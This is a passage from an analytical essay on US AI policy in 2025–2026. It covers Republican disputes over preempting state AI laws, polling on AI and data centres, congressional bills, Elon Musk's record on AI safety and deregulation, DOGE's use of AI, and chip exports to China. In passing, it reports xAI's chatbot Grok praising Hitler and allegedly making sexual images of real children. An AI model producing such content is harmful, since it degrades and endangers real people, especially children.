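The populists objected for different reasons. Bannon warned that AI would wipe out administrative and technical jobs for people under 30, and he distrusted the billionaires who wanted to be left alone to build it. Greene argued that nobody knew what AI could do in ten years, so barring states from regulating it for that long was dangerous. DeSantis cited political censorship, apps that prey on children, stolen creative work, and data centres' use of power and water. In December 2025 he proposed state rules on several of these, and he pointed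 out that an executive order could not override a state legislature.

In a September 2025 speech at a conservative conference, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, argued that AI was working against ordinary workers. He also attacked what he called transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human limits. Most Republican critics had argued with investors about policy, but Hawley came closer to disputing the philosophy of e/acc itself, because Verdon's *Notes* had said that the movement had no particular allegiance to biological life.

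Their case is strongest on children. Parents had sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, Congress had passed little to help, and a moratorium would have stopped states from writing rules specifically for chatbots. Greene's point about uncertainty is also good. Accelerationists argue that officials don't yet understand AI well enough to regulate it, but if so, nobody can know that states should have no AI rules for the next decade.

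The argument is weaker on jobs. Hardly any state law would have stopped a company from replacing its staff with software, so the moratorium made little difference to the workers Bannon worried about. The populists also do not consistently favour states' rights. Hawley wants strong federal rules for AI companies, and a future Congress could use the same power to override a state law he likes. Distrust of large technology companies united these politicians, and Vance had tried and failed to calm it with his talk of two tribes.

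By September 2026 Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", according to Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*.

### Public opinion and data centres

Republican politicians who opposed preemption had little to fear from their voters. The table shows results from three national surveys from 2025. Gallup ran one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, and the Pew Research Center ran the other two. Pew counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.

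| Survey | Dates and sample | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April 25 to May 5, 2025; 3,128 adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% |
| Pew | June 9 to 15, 2025; 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Pew | March 24 to 30, 2025; 3,605 adults | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |

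Gallup asked people to choose between speed and rules, almost exactly the choice that accelerationists present, and nearly four in five Republicans chose rules. Gallup did not ask who should write them. Someone who wants AI to be safe might well prefer a single federal law, and Republicans' greater trust in national regulation, probably helped by having Trump in office, suggests that many would. The surveys suggest that Republicans would object to a moratorium that replaces state rules with nothing, but not to a federal law with real requirements.

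Opposition to data centres is easier to see, because people complain at council meetings about noise, water and electricity bills. Heatmap, a climate news site, surveyed 3,741 registered voters from August 22 to 29, 2025, and found that only 44 per cent would welcome a data centre near their home. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Of the elected officials it found speaking against projects, 55 per cent were Republicans and 45 per cent Democrats. Developers often build in rural places that Republicans represent, so this split doesn't prove that Republican voters dislike data centres more.

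One likely reason the White House left data-centre infrastructure out of its preemption plans is that overriding a county's decision about its own land would have set Trump against local Republicans. Voters would have understood the dispute easily because data centres can affect their power bills.

### Preemption in Congress since March 2026

The White House published its proposals for a federal law on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state AI laws. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a detailed plan, and expected Republicans to struggle to fit all of it into one bill that Democrats could also support. EPIC called it "light on protection". Blackburn, the senator who sank the moratorium, had released her own competing draft two days earlier.

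In June, Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would preempt some state laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

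Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses and people who use AI, and set conditions for what they buy. Developers would still face many state laws, but only one set of rules on the subjects covered by the California and New York safety acts.

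The alarm of September 2026 made more members of Congress willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might take a long time. Dozens of AI bills were already pending, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, Trump's ally in the Michigan Senate race, said AI development had to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted a summit with the AI laboratories first, and agreed with Sacks that companies worried about the pace of development could slow themselves down.

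Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set minimum requirements and states could keep stricter ones. This would help a company facing fifty sets of state rules only in states whose laws were weaker than the federal one. Accelerationists had spent 18 months asking Congress for a ceiling, which would prevent states from imposing stricter rules than the federal ones. Trump could veto a bill that set only a floor.

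## Elon Musk between extinction warnings and deregulation

Most of the investors who wanted Congress to override state AI laws thought people exaggerated the danger of an AI catastrophe. Elon Musk, who spent far more than any of them to elect Trump, had been warning of one since 2014. That year he called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared careless development to summoning a demon, according to Outlook Business' *xAI CEO Musk Says He “Resisted AI Too Long”*. Some people who shared his fears hoped he would restrain the new president.

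### Musk's record before the 2024 election

Musk has often warned about AI and helped to speed it up within a few weeks or months.

| Date | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models | Incorporated his own AI company, xAI |
| July and August 2024 | Supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill | Endorsed Trump, whose party had promised to repeal Biden's AI order |
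| Early 2025 | Put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20 per cent | Led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff tried to replace officials' work with AI |
| August 2026 | Told employees that people would inevitably lose control of AI | Bought the coding company Cursor to catch up with competitors |
| September 2026 | Backed Anthropic's call to slow down | Signed a White House accord with no binding limits |

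The pause letter came out about two weeks after Musk incorporated xAI, which he did not announce until July 2023. A pause then would have suited a new company with no model of its own. But in 2015 Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the letter, and he had no AI company to protect when he promised the money.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence that he would accept rules. On August 26, 2024, he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, and that he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. He was suing OpenAI at the time, so he may not have minded a bill that burdened it, but the bill would have imposed the same duties on his own company, xAI, because it covered both companies' largest models.

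Musk had endorsed Trump six weeks earlier. He spent about $290 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, most of it through his own super PAC, America PAC. He campaigned mainly on immigration, free speech and government waste. There's no public sign that he asked Trump for anything on AI safety in return.

### Musk's influence on AI policy in 2025

After the election, Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told the Guardian that Musk might persuade Trump to adopt tougher AI safety standards. In April 2025 Hausenloy still thought Musk might have been "one of the more moderating influences on the president", if only on AI.

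There is little public evidence that Musk made Trump more cautious about AI. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when Musk was closer to him than almost anyone. Musk had no formal part in the AI policy review that followed, and seems to have left the subject to David Sacks, a former PayPal colleague. He may have argued for caution in private, but the orders Trump signed in those months show no sign of it.

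Musk opposed projects that stood to benefit OpenAI. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, and Musk replied on X that the companies didn't have the money. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May he tried to block an OpenAI data-centre deal in Abu Dhabi because it left out xAI. Trump went ahead with both projects. Musk's objections were about money and his own company's share, and neither depended on his worries about AI.

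Musk's cost-cutting also threatened the jobs of some of the people who tested AI for the government. In February 2025 the press reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, including staff at its AI Safety Institute. The AI Safety Institute survived, but Musk, the public face of the cuts, is not known to have tried to protect it.

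Musk left the government at the end of May and within days was attacking Trump's budget bill, chiefly for adding to the deficit. The bill still contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked a law like SB 1047, but the moratorium was not one of his main complaints. In June Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

The quarrel made no visible difference to AI policy. Sacks and Michael Kratsios finished the AI Action Plan on schedule. In July, days after xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on X, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If Musk had been holding the accelerationists back, policy should have changed after he left.

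### The argument that AI expectations produced DOGE

Trump set up DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, as a team inside the White House rather than a real department. Musk directed it in practice until he left. Its staff cancelled contracts, cut jobs and looked for regulations to repeal.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that speculation about artificial general intelligence helped inspire the project. They think AI enthusiasts commonly picture bureaucracy as a chain in which each layer of officials slightly distorts a leader's order, and believe AI agents would pass the order on perfectly. Someone who accepts this picture, thinks officials exist to carry out the president's programme, and expects such AI within a year or two has little reason to keep the officials.

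Some people close to the administration did think this way. Farrell and Shalizi report that shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person connected with DOGE whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person said it would not, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. They also quote Dean Ball, who predicted shortly before joining the White House that chief executives would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. Ball noted that Republicans were meanwhile promoting "unitary executive" theory, under which the president has complete control of the executive branch.

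Farrell discusses e/acc separately in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He calls e/acc an important part of the intellectual mix and traces the influence mainly to the older accelerationism of Nick Land. Arguments for replacing officials with software often borrow Land's vocabulary, especially the word "machinic". These ideas could plausibly have reached DOGE through Andreessen, who credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" in his manifesto and helped recruit people for Musk's team.

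### What DOGE did with AI

DOGE's most ambitious plan was to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In spring 2025 WIRED reported that a recruiter who had co-founded a startup called AccelerateX was looking for engineers to build agents that could do the work of at least 70,000 full-time federal employees. There is no public evidence that the agents replaced anywhere near that many people.

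At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer used a language model to pick out contracts the department could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". ProPublica found that his program read only the first few pages of each contract and invented some of the prices, valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only $35,000. The program marked over 2,000 contracts for cancellation, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them by the time ProPublica published.

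DOGE also built a tool to find regulations that the law did not strictly require. By July 2025, according to the Washington Post, the housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. The tool's designers hoped to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Officials still had to review its results, and some told the Post that it had misread the law.

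Most of the roughly 300,000 people who left the federal workforce in 2025 accepted offers to resign, retired or lost their jobs in ordinary dismissals. The government did not wait for software that could do their work. That November Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation. Kupor had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, but he joined the government after Musk left.

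### Objections to Farrell's account

Republicans wanted to remove officials long before they expected AI to replace them. In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Trump signed an order known as Schedule F that would have made many civil servants easier to fire. Russell Vought, the budget director, had his own plans to cut the bureaucracy and continued with them after Musk left. Farrell accepts much of this. He and Shalizi write that there were "many overlapping causes", and Farrell says he would be startled to learn that Vought had been reading online manifestos about technology.

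The evidence about motives is also thin, consisting of one anonymous conversation and some essays by people who did not run DOGE. Ball described a possibility without saying he wanted it, and Farrell and Shalizi concede that his politics are more complicated than the passage suggests. This evidence shows that the argument was circulating near DOGE, but not that Musk fired anyone because of it.

The case for e/acc's influence is even weaker because Farrell uses the name more broadly than Verdon did. If a machine made two million officials obey the president exactly, one man would have more central control than any regulator Verdon complained about. DOGE shared e/acc's impatience and some of its vocabulary, but its aim came from the Republican theory of presidential power.

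Farrell and Shalizi's separate argument that the plan could not have worked holds up better. Government programmes often have conflicting goals. Officials running public works in the 1930s, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping unemployed people immediately. An AI system can suggest a compromise, but it can't determine from the data how much of one goal to give up for the other. Somebody would still have to make that political choice, even with a more capable model.

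### xAI's growth and its dealings with the government

By early 2026 xAI was one of the largest buyers of computing power in the world. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), an article in Puck, reports that xAI built Colossus, its first data centre in Memphis, in 122 days and raised $20 billion in January. SpaceX bought the company in February. A month later Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

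The merger put Grok inside a company the government already depended on for rockets and satellites. The government was also buying Grok itself, under the Pentagon contract and the 42-cent agreement with other agencies. These ties helped the company in court after the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI for running gas turbines without permits at its second Memphis data centre. In June 2026 the Justice Department sided with the company, arguing in a filing quoted by Techdirt that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security because they powered AI that supported military operations.

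Musk's influence on AI policy that year is harder to establish. On May 21, hours before a planned ceremony, Trump called off an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House by appealing to accelerationists on its staff, including some in the vice president's office. Musk called a similar report in the Washington Post "false". He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign (The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026)).

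Both accounts may be partly right. A person familiar with the events said Trump phoned Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, after announcing the delay, and then told his staff the order could not go forward. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) gives Sacks the larger role. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Musk probably only confirmed a decision Trump was already inclined to make. But Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the order, and there is no sign that Musk used his call to support it.

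### Musk in the slowdown debate

That summer Musk began calling for AI companies to cooperate. In a July interview with The Economist, he proposed that labs give one another time to check new models for dangers before release, and report their findings to the US and Chinese governments. He wanted Chinese developers to take part, according to *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He also said he would set aside his feud with Sam Altman for the good of the world.

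On September 12, hours after Dario Amodei published his essay asking the industry to slow down, Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Two days later he said on a podcast that people should believe employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who called their own models dangerous. He repeated his proposal that companies test one another's models (EFE, 2026, *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*). Experts quoted in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) thought a sweeping agreement with China was unlikely.

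Musk now disagreed with Trump and Sacks, who had dismissed the alarm as a hoax and a "psyop", but he kept his access to the White House. On September 29 he sat on Trump's left at a lunch there and signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with five other technology leaders (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord lets each company choose its auditor, whereas Musk had wanted competitors to inspect one another. Around the same time, he said that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*).

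That day Trump also told agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Within a week Musk promised to rename his AI division from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

### Three explanations of Musk's behaviour

Musk may be sincere but fatalistic. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he told Cursor's employees in August 2026 that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore objects that if nobody can control such a system, it makes no difference who builds it. But a developer might still influence what a system values before losing control of it, and Musk said in 2023 that a "maximally curious" AI would want to keep humanity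 around because people are interesting. Landymore reports no such argument from the meeting.

Fatalism explains why Musk would build AI despite fearing it. It does not explain as well why he apparently did not ask the president in 2025, when he had influence with him, for any of the rules he had supported in California. Someone who thinks regulation is hopeless might not seek it, but Musk had supported SB 1047, and in 2026 he proposed joint inspections.

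Musk's commercial interests explain more of the timing of his calls for caution. He called for a pause in 2023, when xAI had no product, and for a slowdown in 2026, when he admitted that it had "fallen behind". Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, describes the $60 billion purchase of Cursor as an attempt to catch up. Mutual testing would also let his engineers see better models early. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, doubts the executives' calls for safety more generally, but he mostly criticizes Amodei, whose proposals he finds toothless.

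But Musk was warning about AI nine years before he founded xAI, so commercial interests cannot explain the warnings themselves. Those interests also conflict now, because SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, which might need less of it in a real slowdown. In September 2025 Musk said Anthropic could never win, but by the following July he was calling it the clear leader and promising never to "cut them off in a way that hurt them badly" (Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026).

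Or Musk may be inconsistent. Fortune (2025) reported that at the July 2025 launch of a new version of Grok, he wondered what purpose people would serve once machines did all the work, yet he kept developing AI. His company's safety record is also poor. New Mexico has sued Musk personally, along with his companies, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). He could sincerely fear extinction and still neglect more ordinary harms, but a company that ignored such warnings would be a poor choice to be the first to build an uncontrollable AI.

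The commercial explanation best accounts for how Musk used his access to Trump, since his known interventions in 2025 were against OpenAI. His warnings are probably sincere too, but he has rarely given anything up for them. He could slow his own company without a law or an agreement with anyone. In late November 2026, two months after he endorsed a slowdown, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) described him complaining about his AI division's progress. He had reportedly renamed its engineers' chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete".

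## Competition with China as a rival explanation

Musk wanted Chinese laboratories to take part in his plan for companies to test one another's models, but Trump treated those laboratories as the reason not to slow down at all. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". His officials have defended much of their AI policy by pointing to China. If China was their real reason, they may not have needed e/acc, because fear of China could have led people who had never heard of Verdon to the same policies.

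The argument has four steps:

1. AI will decide which countries have the most economic and military power.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Regulation slows the leader down, and China will not slow down to match.
4. Regulating American AI companies is therefore a risk to national security.

The first two steps have supporters in both parties. The third is the main argument against regulation, and it depends on a rarely stated assumption that the time a country loses to a safety rule does more harm than the accidents, thefts and misuse the rule prevents. Hausenloy reported that Ted Cruz gave a cruder version on his podcast, saying that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

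One way to check whether this argument explains Trump's policy better than e/acc does is to see which came first. Another is to look at chip exports, because officials who mainly fear China should refuse sales that officials who mainly want to help American companies would allow.

### The argument before Trump's return

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commissioners published their final report in March 2021, more than a year before the first e/acc posts. They wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it within a decade. They wanted much more federal money for AI research and wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making chips. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sat on the commission,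 so companies that stood to gain from such spending helped make the case for it from the start.

Biden acted on this concern in October 2022, when his Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines and expert help China would need to make its own. A few weeks earlier, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America should keep as large a lead as possible. Nvidia responded to the restrictions by designing slower chips for China that fell just within the limits. Commerce tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit, the H20. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rules, describes the controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" ever since.

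Congress heard the same argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the 2023 and 2024 "Oversight of AI" hearings, lists "AI nationalism" among the recurring ideas in the testimony. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

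On October 24, 2024, two weeks before the election, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He told agencies to use the best models for defence and intelligence, to help attract foreign experts, and to protect American AI companies from foreign spies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that the memorandum turned the National AI Research Resource, once meant as a counterweight to the big companies, into a project for national competitiveness. Biden's officials were apparently blunter in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found that every background conversation with his senior staff "came back to China".

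The timing clearly fits the race argument, since both parties had accepted its first two steps before any of e/acc's friends reached the White House. But Biden's officials accepted those steps without concluding that the government should leave AI companies alone.

### Why Biden's officials wanted safety testing as well

In the same memorandum, Biden told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, to see whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to run classified tests of their own.

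His officials thought such tests would help America compete. A model that teaches people how to make a pathogen endangers the country that built it, and a lead does little good if China can steal the model weights. Soldiers and intelligence officers are also slow to use a system they don't trust. In a speech that day, Sullivan argued that confidence in a model's safety would let the government adopt it faster. The chip controls also helped, since a country that is slowing its rival down can more easily spend a few weeks on testing.

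Sullivan left office warning that the next few years would decide both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. Hausenloy noticed that officials who fear only China tend to want to speed America up, while those who also fear AI itself would rather hold China back, because they see no use in winning if America then loses control of the AI it has built.

Biden's officials never had to decide how much delay they would accept, because the tests were voluntary and short. But their example shows that believing in a race with China does not settle how to regulate AI. Moving from Biden's policy to Trump's also required believing that safety rules were burdensome and the dangers small. E/acc offered reasons to believe this, as did the free-market think tanks, the investors and the Republican platform.

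### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order. R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. On January 27, as investors reacted, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

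Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Trump called it a wake-up call. Sacks wrote that it showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same.

The dates do not support Sacks's argument, because Trump had revoked Biden's AI order a week before the DeepSeek panic, and Commerce had never finished the order's main reporting rule. DeepSeek gave officials a better defence of a decision they had already made.

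R1 did make the second step of the argument more convincing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Companies quickly cited China in their requests to the government. In its submission for the AI Action Plan that March, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

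People who wanted different policies also cited R1 as evidence. Amodei argued that it strengthened the case for chip controls, because DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia chips and its founder had called the American restrictions his main difficulty. Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off nearly all cooperation with China on AI. Opponents of the controls replied that a shortage of chips had only led Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. A single model release could hardly settle these disputes, and I know of nobody prominent who reversed their policy because of it.

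### China hawks and the American technology stack

Trump's supporters agree that America should beat China at AI, but they disagree about selling it chips.

The China hawks want to sell China as few advanced chips as possible. Chinese companies have good engineers and plenty of electricity, so they most lack computing power, and every advanced chip that reaches them helps make up that shortage. Hawks in Congress include Republicans such as Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Democratic senators pressing Trump over his dealings with China's leader, Xi Jinping, so Democrats were often more hawkish than the president on this subject.

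The other group wants the world to run on the American "stack", meaning the layers of chips, cloud services, models and software that developers build on. Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, all argued for some version of this. The argument is that American companies keep the profits and set the standards if developers abroad learn to use Nvidia's chips, but Huawei gets those customers without having to compete for them if America refuses to sell. Huang said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

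This argument is fairly strong for countries such as Brazil or Malaysia, which can choose between suppliers and may keep the one they choose first. It is much weaker for China, because Xi's government has spent years trying to replace American chips and is unlikely to let its companies depend on them for long. In the meantime, those companies could train models on any chips Nvidia had sold them.

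### What Trump decided about chips

Trump both tightened and loosened the controls, sometimes within a few months. An official who put security first would keep the controls and close the gaps in them, while one who put sales first would loosen them and perhaps ask for a share of the revenue.

| Date | Decision | Terms | Motive it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Nvidia must have a licence for each sale | Security |
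| May 2025 | Drop Biden's AI diffusion rule | No worldwide licensing system; ban on the best chips for China stays | Either |
| July 2025 | Promote exports of American AI | Federal finance and diplomatic help for complete packages | Either |
| July and August 2025 | Allow the H20 again | Nvidia to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales | Commercial |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allow the more powerful H200 | Case-by-case licences; 25 per cent tariff | Commercial |
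| November 2026 | Restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Licences for data centres above a set size | Security |

Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before he left office. It let close allies buy American AI chips almost freely, barred sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and limited how many chips most other countries could have. The limits were meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries. Nvidia and several governments objected that Biden was insulting friendly countries and pushing them towards Chinese suppliers. In May, shortly before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

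Either group could defend that decision. A hawk might think the rule too complicated to enforce, and an exporter would welcome its end. The timing suggests that sales were the motive, since Trump was touring the Gulf that week and announcing large AI deals there. The promised replacement did not appear, and according to Morrison Foerster, Commerce formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026. The rescission also removed a set of controls on exporting model weights, although Commerce had found in June that it could use export law against two of Anthropic's models anyway.

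Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's limits, and it was much better at running models than at training them. Trump's officials stopped its sale to China in April 2025, and Nvidia said it expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and commitments it could no longer use. The government allowed sales again in July, after Huang lobbied Trump in person. Lutnick said on television that America wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology. He also tied the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China had been withholding.

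In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that its rival AMD would do the same for a similar chip. The payment is hard to justify on security grounds. If the H20 could help the Chinese army, paying the US government would not make it less useful to that army, and if the chip was harmless, Nvidia should not have needed permission to sell it. There was little revenue to share anyway, because Chinese officials soon discouraged their companies from buying the H20.

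Trump signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* on the day he published the AI Action Plan. He told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for particular countries, with chips, data systems, models, security and applications for uses such as farming or health care. The government would help the groups it selected with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but they still had to obey export controls. Trump's stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on the technology of America's adversaries, which hawks and exporters could both support. E/acc's founders had wanted people to have powerful AI without asking a government, so they might have been less keen on officials picking the companies.

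The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, by the measure the export rules use, and is good at training models as well as running them. Trump met Xi in the autumn of 2025 and announced in December that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. Commerce began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the change followed months of lobbying by Huang.

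The government's share rose to 25 per cent and took the form of a tariff. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, and it had to bring them into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China. The arrangement probably required this detour because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve Nvidia H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, received American approval. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the limit at 100,000 chips per company. If all ten were allowed that many, the government had agreed to let China's leading AI developers buy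 about a million chips.

They got far fewer, because this time China held up deliveries. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found almost no deliveries by July. The first arrived in August, on China's condition that companies keep most of their chips outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. Nvidia reported sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, so the American government's share was at most about $600 million.

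Xi's officials evidently took dependence on the American stack as seriously as Sacks did, so they would not permit much of it.

### Chips at the end of 2026

Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Commerce and the Justice Department replied that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

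On November 16 the administration closed a gap that hawks had complained about for years. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them from data centres in places like Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly 750 H200s. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to get permission. These limits on third countries look similar to the diffusion rule, which the same document rescinds.

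In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than taking credit for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* reported that the cabinet was divided over the chips that had reached China.

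A day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason. The government still allows the sales case by case.

Congress may soon make the decision harder to reverse. In July, lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The others concern tracking chips after their sale and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on Chinese chipmakers. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) against adding such controls because they would harm the American chip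 industry. But on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The hawks had more votes for these measures than the accelerationists had for preemption of state AI laws, which Republican leaders had been unable to put into the same annual bill a year earlier.

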